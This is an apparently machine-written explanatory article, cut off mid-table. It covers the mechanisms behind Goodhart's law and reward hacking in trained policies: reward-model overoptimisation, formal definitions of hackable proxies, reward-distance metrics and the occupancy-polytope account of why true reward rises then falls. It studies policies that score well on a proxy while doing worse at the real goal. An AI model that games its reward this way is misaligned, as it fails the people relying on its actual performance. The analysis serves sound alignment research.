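# Why Optimising a Misspecified Reward First Helps and Then Harms: The Mechanisms Behind Goodhart's Law in Trained Policies

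## Background: policies, proxy rewards and the curve to be explained

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to track it less well once people are under pressure to raise the measure. In machine learning, the law applies to programs that learn by earning a numerical reward, which stands in for what the designers want. Training on this reward often improves behaviour at first and then makes it worse, even as the reward keeps rising.

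In 2009 the New Zealand government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency department patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals using length-of-stay records from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews. Patients saw real improvements in the first 18 months. After that, staff increasingly met the target by signing patients off the computer before they had left, or by moving them to short-stay units, where the six-hour clock no longer ran. One hospital rose from 55.5% to 97.8% on the target measure. By 2012 it was recording 24% of its emergency patients as having stayed less than 15 minutes, mostly people referred by family doctors who went straight through to a short-stay unit. The study documents falling morale and distrust of the figures, but it does not show that patients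 ended up worse off than they would have been without a target. It is therefore better evidence for the early gain and the widening gap between measured and actual performance than for an outright fall in actual performance.

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any regular pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control events. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper, lists it as the first reference to the law. The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

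### Policies, returns and occupancy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually describes its problems as Markov decision processes. A *state* is a situation the learner can be in, and an *action* is a choice available to it there. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

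Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards over a whole run, and the expected return is its average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

Much of the theory becomes simpler with one further notion, the *occupancy measure*. It is a list with one entry for each pair of state and action, recording how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted:

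η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The expected return is then the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's occupancy times its reward. Most of the results in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) rely on this identity.

A cleaning robot starts at its dock, where it can wait or leave. If it leaves, it reaches a room and cleans forever. Waiting earns 0, leaving earns −1, each step of cleaning earns 3, and γ is ½. If the robot leaves at once, leaving has an occupancy of 1, because it happens once with no discount, and cleaning has an occupancy of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The expected return is therefore 1 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 2, which is also the sum of the discounted rewards at each step. If the robot instead tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to leave, it is still at the dock at step t with probability (½)ᵗ. Multiplying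 by γᵗ gives (¼)ᵗ, which sums to 4/3 over all steps, so waiting and leaving each have an occupancy of 2/3. Occupancies always total 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here, so cleaning also has an occupancy of 2/3.

| Policy at the dock | Wait | Leave | Clean | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nothing gets lost in moving from policies to occupancies. Dividing the coin-tosser's 2/3 for waiting by its 4/3 for the dock as a whole gives back the probability of ½. And the reward function plays no part in the three middle columns. A true reward and a proxy reward are just two sets of weights on the same list of numbers, so Goodhart's law becomes a question about how that list moves when training pushes up one weighted sum, and what the movement does to the other. (The coin-tosser's row also lies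 on the straight line between the other two rows, a fact on which the geometric explanation of the curve depends.)

In the simpler setup often used for language models, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the run ends after that action. Occupancy is then the probability of each answer.

### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers learn one from people's judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, followed what was already the standard method. It starts with a language model trained on human demonstrations, called the reference policy. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers then use many such comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives an answer a single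 score.

The usual way of linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. A reinforcement learning algorithm then samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model instead of asking people, and shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

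*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of reward now widely used besides human comparisons: another AI model acting as judge, and automatic checks such as unit tests for code. Both are still proxies, because an AI judge has its own blind spots and a check on the final answer doesn't assess how the policy reached it.

*Best-of-n* optimises the reward model's score without further training. The model draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

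To compare amounts of optimisation, researchers need a measure of how far a policy has moved from where it began. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the new policy π from the reference policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all answers y

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference rarely gave. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two answers. Shifting to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Putting all the probability on an answer that used to appear 2% of the time gives log 50, or 3.9 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, provided that ties in score are negligible. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000,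 so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, or cap the divergence.

KL divergence is a fair measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward. Part of the reason is that a policy can drift in ways that increase KL but affect neither the proxy nor the true reward.

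### The Goodhart curve

Mapping the curve with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore let a large, fixed reward model play the part of the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which went into a held-out test set, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the rest to serve as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies. Proxy scores went on rising; gold scores rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score under best-of-n by

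R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak comes at d = α/2β and the whole gain has gone at d = α/β. In terms of KL divergence, the policy is back where it started after four times the distance that took it to its best point. They settled on this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a stiffer test than a good fit after the fact. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d(α − β log d), a slower decline.

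The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula again described the results well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. In both sets of experiments, though, the "true" reward itself comes from a model, so the results don't measure any difference between that reward and what people want.

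A case small enough to work by hand appears in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the rare answer has in abundance, and the resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. So the proxy is right about the two common answers and wrong about the rare one, which it puts on top. Best-of-n picks the rare answer whenever it turns up in the sample at all, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It is left with the mediocre answer only if all n draws produce it, with probability 0.49ⁿ. The averages follow:

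| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

True quality peaks at n = 4 and has dropped below its starting value by n = 20. The proxy score never stops rising.

This rise and fall is what *Goodharting* means here; work on reward models calls it overoptimisation. *Reward hacking* is the wider class, taking in every case where a policy scores well on the proxy and poorly on the true reward. Some of those cases have no good phase at all. Had the proxy in the example also preferred the mediocre answer to the good one, true quality would have dropped from the second sample onwards. (Formally, a proxy is hackable when some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which says nothing about the order in which training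 meets gains and losses.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Training further on a plateau only wastes computing time, but training past a peak makes the policy worse at the true goal than it already was, so choosing when to stop becomes part of the design.

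### From names to mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the best-known classification of these failures, distinguishes four variants. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the relationship seen among ordinary cases no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as a teacher would by altering the grades. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents exploit the measure for their own aims, as New Zealand's hospital staff did when they stopped the clock.

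These names help sort cases, but they do not imply that the true reward will rise and then fall. They are defined by a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, after which the true reward could fall, stall or merely grow more slowly than the proxy. Regressional Goodhart, for example, can occur without any fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, but by less than the proxy suggests. They attribute the fall in their own experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart, which is plausible, but they offer this as an expectation and did not isolate the effect. Saying that the relationship changed once outputs became unusual also nearly restates the fall. It does not explain which unusual outputs the policy reaches, how soon it reaches them, or why the proxy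 overrates them rather than underrating them.

A mechanistic explanation has to supply those steps. "Mechanistic" here means showing how optimising the proxy changes the policy, and how that change affects the true reward to produce the curve. It doesn't require looking inside a neural network. The explanation has to account for four facts.

One feature to explain is the early rise in true reward that often comes from optimising an imperfect proxy. In the three-answer example, it happens because, with few samples, nearly all the choices are between the two common answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. A general account must explain when and why the first steps of optimisation tend to fall where the proxy and true reward agree.

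The policy's true reward rises at first and then falls, even though the proxy and true reward functions are the same at n = 100 as at n = 4. Something else must therefore change as n increases. The size of the proxy's error cannot explain the peak on its own, so an explanation must also include how the policy's exposure to that error grows.

Many imperfect proxies cause no fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount selects exactly the same answers as the true reward. Errors that change the ranking of answers can also be harmless. If the rare answer's proxy score were lowered from 0.64 to 0.60, the proxy would still wrongly rank it above the mediocre answer, but the good answer would now score highest, and true quality would climb steadily towards 0.9. Karwowski and colleagues looked for falls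 systematically. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. True reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they drew their rewards and doesn't predict how often falls occur in language models, but it does show that a proxy's imperfection alone doesn't imply that optimising it will eventually do harm.

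Finally, a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases. Karwowski and colleagues derive this for their setting from the fact that a policy, as it improves, repeatedly reaches the limits of what is possible and has to change direction. But some policies keep gaining true reward after several such changes. An adequate explanation therefore has to show why late steps are riskier than early ones but not always harmful.

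## When a proxy and the true reward rank policies differently

Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward only if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built their definition on this fact. Two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

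J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. A tie under one reward does not count as a reversal.

Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way are *equivalent*, and a reward that gives every policy the same return is *trivial*, since it has no ranking to reverse. A designer would like a proxy between these two cases, one that leaves out part of what matters but is still safe to optimise without limit.

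Skalse's later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, illustrates this relation with two functions common in neural networks, tanh and ReLU. Tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is flat for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. ReLU therefore gives the same value to some inputs that tanh ranks differently, but it never reverses tanh's ranking.

Proxies that look equally reasonable can differ in whether they reverse the true ranking of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards all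 three rooms equally can also reverse the order if their true values differ. It doesn't if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but it does if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms combined.

All of this assumes the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the first proxy is no longer safe. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten has a true return of 1.9 and a proxy return of 0.9. Cleaning only the attic has a return of 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true return is lower.

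### Why mixtures create reversals

The same thing happens in a smaller case, with one decision and three actions.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 3 | 1 |
| Always C | −4 | −2 |
| 90% B, 10% C | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The proxy ranks A and B equally, but it does not reverse the true order of any two of the three pure choices. It does reverse the order of pure A and the mixture with 10% C. Moving from that mixture to pure A raises the proxy return by 0.3 and lowers the true return by 1.3. The same reversal occurs for any mixture of B and C in which C's share is above zero and below 2/7.

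Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. Their proof rests mainly on the fact that return is linear in occupancy.

Start from a policy that gives every action some probability in every state. Its occupancy measure lies inside the set of possible ones, not on the edge, so a small enough step in any direction that the environment allows leads to the occupancy measure of another policy. Along these directions each reward acts as an arrow, and a step raises the return to the extent that it points the arrow's way. Let u be the true reward's arrow and v the proxy's, both scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. Now step in the direction v − u. The two returns change in proportion to

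proxy: v · (v − u) = 1 − cos θ
true: u · (v − u) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, the first is positive and the second is negative, so the step creates a reversal. If θ is zero, the two arrows coincide and the rankings agree everywhere.

In the three-action case, this step moves probability to A, mostly from B. When A gains another 21 percentage points, 18 from B and 3 from C, the proxy return rises by 0.09 and the true return falls by 0.21.

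The claim about small steps is the delicate part of the proof because return is not linear in the action probabilities. Averaging the action probabilities of "always left" and "always right" gives a walker who wanders back and forth along a corridor, whereas tossing a coin once to choose between the two policies gives a walker who keeps to one direction. Skalse and colleagues therefore must show that an open region of policies (one with room to move in every direction) corresponds to an open region of occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the slopes of the two returns directly. That argument also covers policies trained on a faulty simulation of their environment, where the error is in the predicted consequences of actions, not in the reward.

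Considering only good policies does not help either, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region. Examples are the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best return and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

### Where a simplified proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues show that on a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, are one such set. The proof gradually turns the true reward until it points the opposite way. Returns change continuously during the turn, so the first change in the ranking must be a tie, and the reward at that moment is the proxy. For example, turning (1, 3, −4) until A and B tie can give (1, 1, −2).

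The original theorem required only two policies with different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction by showing that the occupancy measures must also not all lie on one line. Those of the robot at its dock do lie on one line, so any reward must rank waiting forever, tossing a coin and leaving at once in that order, in the reverse order, or all equal. If a proxy makes any two of these policies tie, it makes all of them tie and is therefore trivial.

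The unhackable proxies that designers have in mind are usually *simplifications*. A simplification turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, keeps the true reward's existing ties, and reverses no rankings. We can check whether one exists by counting the independent directions in which the policies' occupancy measures differ, then subtracting those accounted for by differences between policies with equal true return. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when at least two directions remain. For A, B and C, two remain, so a non-trivial simplification exists. Once a simplification makes A and B tie, only one direction remains, and no further simplification is possible.

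Designers also can't choose freely which distinctions between policies to drop. Skalse and colleagues describe a world with two states in which each action decides the next state. It has four deterministic policies: always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay put, and switch every time. Of the 24 ways to order them, only 12 can come from a reward function. One of these 12 ranks the policies, from worst to best, as "always 0", "stay", "always 1" and "switch". A reward function can tie the bottom two, with returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, but no non-trivial simplification of this ordering ties the middle two.

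Even some infinite sets of policies are safe. If the set consists of pure C and every mixture of A and B, the proxy ranks all the mixtures equally and, like the true reward, ranks C below them. But if it consists of pure A and every mixture of B and C, the reversal from the table occurs again.

The existence of safe proxies on finite policy sets is of little practical help. Neural-network policies usually give every action some probability and change in small steps, so training passes through mixtures that a finite set leaves out. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* adds that the safe proxy on a finite set is essentially a slight perturbation of the true reward, so a designer who could specify it would have little need for a proxy.

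### Measuring the disagreement

If nearly every proxy is hackable, testing whether a proxy is hackable does little to tell good proxies from bad ones. Measuring the plain distance between two reward functions is also unreliable, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a large distance without changing how policies are ranked. A very small reward function and its negative are close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. A useful measure therefore has to ignore differences that cannot affect the ranking.

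The least obvious of these harmless differences is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the starting state's number remains, and that is the same for every policy. For the robot at its dock, with γ = ½, let Φ be 0 at the dock and 4 in the room. Waiting still earns 0, leaving now earns −1 + ½ × 4 = 1, and cleaning now earns 3 + ½ × 4 − 4 = 1. The rewards change from 0, −1 and 3 to 0, 1 and 1, but the three policies still have returns of 0, 4/3 and 2.

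Like shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves every ranking, and so does redistributing a reward among the possible next states without changing its average. Every change that preserves the full ranking is a combination of these three.

Karwowski and colleagues strip out the irrelevant part of a reward by projection, keeping only the component that lies along directions in which occupancy can vary. The *projected angle* is the angle between what remains of the two rewards. When there is only one decision, projecting amounts to subtracting the average reward, because probability can only move from one action to another. The rewards for A, B and C already average zero, so

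cos θ = (1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (√26 × √6) ≈ 0.961

which gives an angle of about 16°. Adding 10 to every proxy reward would widen the angle between the raw rewards to 82° but leave the projected angle at 16°. A projected angle of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 180° means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

The projected angle belongs to a family of measures called STARC metrics, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. To compare two rewards, a STARC metric first replaces each one with a single representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping or redistribution. It then divides each representative by its size and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank policies the same way. They also prove that a move between policies that does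 not lower the proxy return loses at most a constant times the product of the distance and the full range of true returns. Some such move loses at least a smaller constant times that product. In the three-action case, the worst such move is from B to A, which lowers the true return by 2 out of a range of 7.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, a standard STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with the true return lost by optimising one reward in place of the other. Two earlier measures had correlations of 0.778 and 0.782. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward that differed from the original only by shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the real distance was zero. The estimate for the negated reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the test rewards correctly, so they are more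 useful for comparing proxies than for certifying that one is safe.

### What hackability leaves open

A hackable proxy can be harmless to optimise. Suppose a model starts with A, B and C equally likely, and best-of-n selects on the proxy (1, 1, −2). It returns C only when all n draws are C, and otherwise returns A or B equally often. True reward rises steadily towards 2. The reversal in the table still exists, but best-of-n never makes that move. Now raise A's proxy reward from 1 to 1.1. The projected angle grows only from 16° to 18°, but the curve changes shape:

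| n | True reward, proxy (1, 1, −2) | True reward, proxy (1.1, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.03 |

The angle alone also doesn't determine whether optimising a proxy will raise or lower true quality. In the earlier example with three answers, one of them rare, the projected angle is exactly 90°, yet true quality rose at first. Lowering the rare answer's proxy score from 0.64 to 0.60 removed the later fall entirely but only reduces the angle to 76°. So a proxy at 76° can be harmless, even though one at 18° produces a shallow Goodhart curve. The angle weights all three answers equally, whereas the reference policy produced the rare one only 2% of the time.

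Skalse and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They see the symmetry of their definition as its main weakness. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return makes a pair hackable even if training would never find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They do worry about *simple* behaviour of this kind, because designers might come to trust a policy that learns it early and then loses it as optimisation continues, which is Goodharting. They also say that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", but it does not follow from the theorem that hackable rewards cannot be safely optimised. The proxy (1, 1, −2) is hackable, yet best-of-n can optimise it indefinitely without harm.

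One remedy is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for faulty simulations by counting a reversal only when both returns change by more than a tolerance ε. Applied to rewards, the same test finds a reversal among A, B and C for any tolerance below 0.6. That limit comes from comparing pure A with a mixture of 80% B and 20% C. The test measures the size of a reversal, but it still doesn't show whether training will produce one.

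Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan instead compare the policy that maximises the proxy with a reference policy. Under their definition, as described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy but maximising it gives a lower true return than the reference policy does. Always choosing A maximises the proxy (1.1, 1, −2) and has a true return of 1. That is hacking if the reference policy is the 90–10 mixture of B and C, which has a true return of 2.3, but not if the reference policy picks all three actions equally often, which has a true return of 0.

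Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that neither definition measures how bad the outcome is. Under the first, we can know that a pair of rewards is hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition has a threshold, but the reference policy may already be very good, so a policy can fall below it without doing harm. A single threshold also can't separate a slight shortfall from a disaster. Marklund and colleagues would instead compare the policy with not deploying the system at all. A policy that always picks A is an improvement if not deploying is worth 0, however many reversals the proxy contains, but it does damage if not deploying is worth 2.3.

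## How the limits of the policy space turn improvement into decline

Whether a hackable proxy does harm depends on which policies training passes through, and in what order. Karwowski and colleagues explain the Goodhart curve by tracing that path. While the policy can change in any direction, raising the proxy return also raises the true return, as long as the two rewards point in broadly similar directions. When the policy reaches the boundary of the set of possible policies, training has to change direction, and the new direction can lower the true return.

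### The walls of the policy space

The limits come from two requirements that every occupancy measure meets. No action can have a negative occupancy. And the total occupancy of a state has to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted traffic into it:

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ η(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′, and the last sum is over all states and actions. With γ = ½, the robot's equation for the dock is wait + leave = 1 + ½ × wait, and its equation for the room is clean = ½ × leave + ½ × clean. These two equations leave only one quantity free, so the robot's policies lie on a line.

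Because both requirements are linear, the possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, with flat walls and a finite number of corners. Each wall consists of policies that never take a particular action in a particular state, and each corner is a deterministic policy.

Karwowski and colleagues prove the point about corners by splitting any other policy's occupancy into those of deterministic policies. They choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the original already uses, then subtract a multiple of its occupancy from the original's until an entry of the result reaches zero. The remainder, scaled back up, satisfies the same equations and mixes fewer actions, so repeating the step eventually leaves only deterministic policies. For instance, the coin-tosser's occupancies of 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3 are one third of (2, 0, 0), for always waiting,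 plus two thirds of (0, 1, 1), for leaving at once.

An environment with ten states and four actions in each has a polytope with 10 × 3 = 30 dimensions and up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) corners. Since a return is a weighted sum of occupancies, each reward has one direction in which return rises fastest, and it is the same everywhere in the polytope. The best policy for a reward is the corner furthest in that direction.

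Karwowski and colleagues model training as *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the available direction with the largest gain in proxy return per unit of distance. Inside the polytope every direction is available, so the policy moves straight in the proxy reward's direction. The true return also rises if the projected angle θ between the two rewards is below 90°, because its gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos θ. At a wall, continuing straight would require a negative occupancy, so steepest ascent drops the part of the movement that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it.

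### A path with one turn

In a single decision with three actions, A, B and C, suppose the proxy rewards are (3, 2, −5) and the true rewards are (1, 3, −4). The policy starts by choosing each action equally often. The angle between the rewards is about 23°, so the proxy looks good. Steepest ascent on the proxy first moves probability from C to A and B in a 3 to 2 ratio. Once C's probability reaches zero, it moves probability from B to A.

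| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| C runs out | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0 | 2.53 | 1.93 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Splitting each reward into two patterns shows why the turn does harm:

proxy: (3, 2, −5) = 2.5 × (1, 1, −2) + 0.5 × (1, −1, 0)
true: (1, 3, −4) = 2 × (1, 1, −2) − 1 × (1, −1, 0)

The pattern (1, 1, −2) replaces C with equal amounts of A and B, which greatly increases both returns. The pattern (1, −1, 0) replaces B with A, which raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. At first the policy can make both changes at once, and the true return rises because dropping C adds far more than the shift towards A takes away. Once C is gone, the policy can raise the proxy return only by replacing B with A. This adds the last 0.47 of proxy return and lowers the true return by 0.93.

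Both rewards and the 23° angle between them stay fixed throughout, so the proxy gets no better or worse. The early rise and the later fall both occur because the set of moves still open to the policy changes.

### When a turn lowers the true return

A turn in the path doesn't always lower the true return. If the true reward is instead (3, 1, −4), which ranks A above B as the proxy does, the path is the same but the true return rises from 0 to 2.07 and then to 3.

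According to Karwowski and colleagues, the true return can start falling only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the wall's *normal*, the direction pointing straight out through the wall. In the example, the normal to the wall where C runs out is (1, 1, −2), and the proxy makes an angle of 6.6° with it. The condition is not sufficient, because it holds in both the harmful case, where the rewards are 23° apart, and the harmless one, where they are 9.5° apart.

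An exact condition needs one more angle. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the normal, and ψ the angle between the true reward and the normal. Taking the proxy's direction, removing the part along the normal and measuring what remains against the true reward shows that the true return falls along the wall exactly when

cos θ < cos φ · cos ψ

In both cases ψ is 16.1°, so the right-hand side is 0.954. The left-hand side is 0.923 in the harmful case and 0.986 in the harmless one. The difference is visible on a flat diagram, where the true reward (1, 3, −4) lies on the opposite side of the normal from the proxy and (3, 1, −4) lies on the same side. Since cos ψ is at most 1, the exact condition implies the weaker one.

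The orientation of the policy space's boundaries, which the environment determines, matters as much as the quality of the proxy. Two proxies that are equally accurate, as measured by their angle to the true reward, can produce opposite results because the policy stops using different actions first. This also explains why many imperfect proxies never cause the true reward to fall.

### Why later turns are riskier

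Most paths turn more than once. In the environment with ten states and four actions, a random initial policy uses all 40 state-action pairs. A deterministic policy that visits every state uses only ten, so a path from one to the other must reduce the use of the remaining 30 to zero.

The central result about these turns is that, under steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one leg of the path to the next (Karwowski et al., Proposition 3). Suppose some leg were steeper than the one before it. Because the polytope is convex, every point on the straight line from the start of the earlier leg to the end of the later one is a possible occupancy measure. This line gains as much proxy return as the two legs together, over no more distance, so its slope is at least their average slope, which is greater than the slope of the earlier leg. Steepest ascent would therefore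 have taken the straight line instead of the earlier leg.

Proposition 3 rules out a policy that instead slides along a wall first and then heads straight for the proxy's optimum. Travelling in the proxy's own direction gives the largest possible slope, and a leg with a larger slope can't follow one with a smaller slope. A commenter had asked about this order on LessWrong, the online forum where Karwowski and colleagues summarised their work in October 2023.

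The slope is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the policy's direction of travel and the proxy's direction, so a falling slope means that the policy is turning away from the proxy. While that angle stays below 90° − θ, the direction of travel is less than 90° from the true reward, so the true return can't fall. Beyond that threshold it can, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to derive a rule for stopping early.

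An example with four actions has both safe and harmful turns. The proxy reward is (4, 3, −1, −6), the true reward is (2, 4, −1, −5), and the policy again starts from equal probabilities. The rewards are 17° apart, so the threshold is 73°.

| Leg of the path | Proxy gain per unit distance | Angle from the proxy's direction | Proxy return at the end | True return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until D runs out | 7.87 | 0° | 2.58 | 2.13 |
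| Until C runs out | 3.74 | 62° | 3.56 | 2.89 |
| Until B runs out | 0.71 | 85° | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The true return goes on rising after the first turn, as the threshold guarantees, and falls after the second.

Karwowski and colleagues conclude that Goodharting becomes more likely as optimisation pressure grows. The proposition shows only that the true return could fall under more of the possible true rewards. Turning this into a probability requires an assumption about which true rewards are likely. If the true reward is equally likely to point in any direction at an angle θ from the proxy, the chance that a given leg lowers the true return is zero up to the threshold, never decreases as the angle of travel grows, and never exceeds one half. Late legs are therefore riskier than early ones, but even the last is more likely to raise the true return than to lower it. A real proxy may do worse,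 because its errors needn't point in random directions.

### Paths that bend instead of turning

Steepest ascent through the space of occupancy measures is an idealisation, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow it roughly, because those methods also climb a gradient. Their large experiments use two other procedures. *Maximal causal entropy* finds the policy that maximises the proxy reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's choices. *Boltzmann rationality* chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best return the policy could still achieve after taking that action. In both, lowering α increases the optimisation pressure.

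When there is only one decision, the two procedures give the same policies. For the proxy (3, 2, −5) and the true reward (1, 3, −4), they produce the following path:

| 1/α | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 41% | 10% | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.02% | 2.73 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 2.88 | 1.24 |

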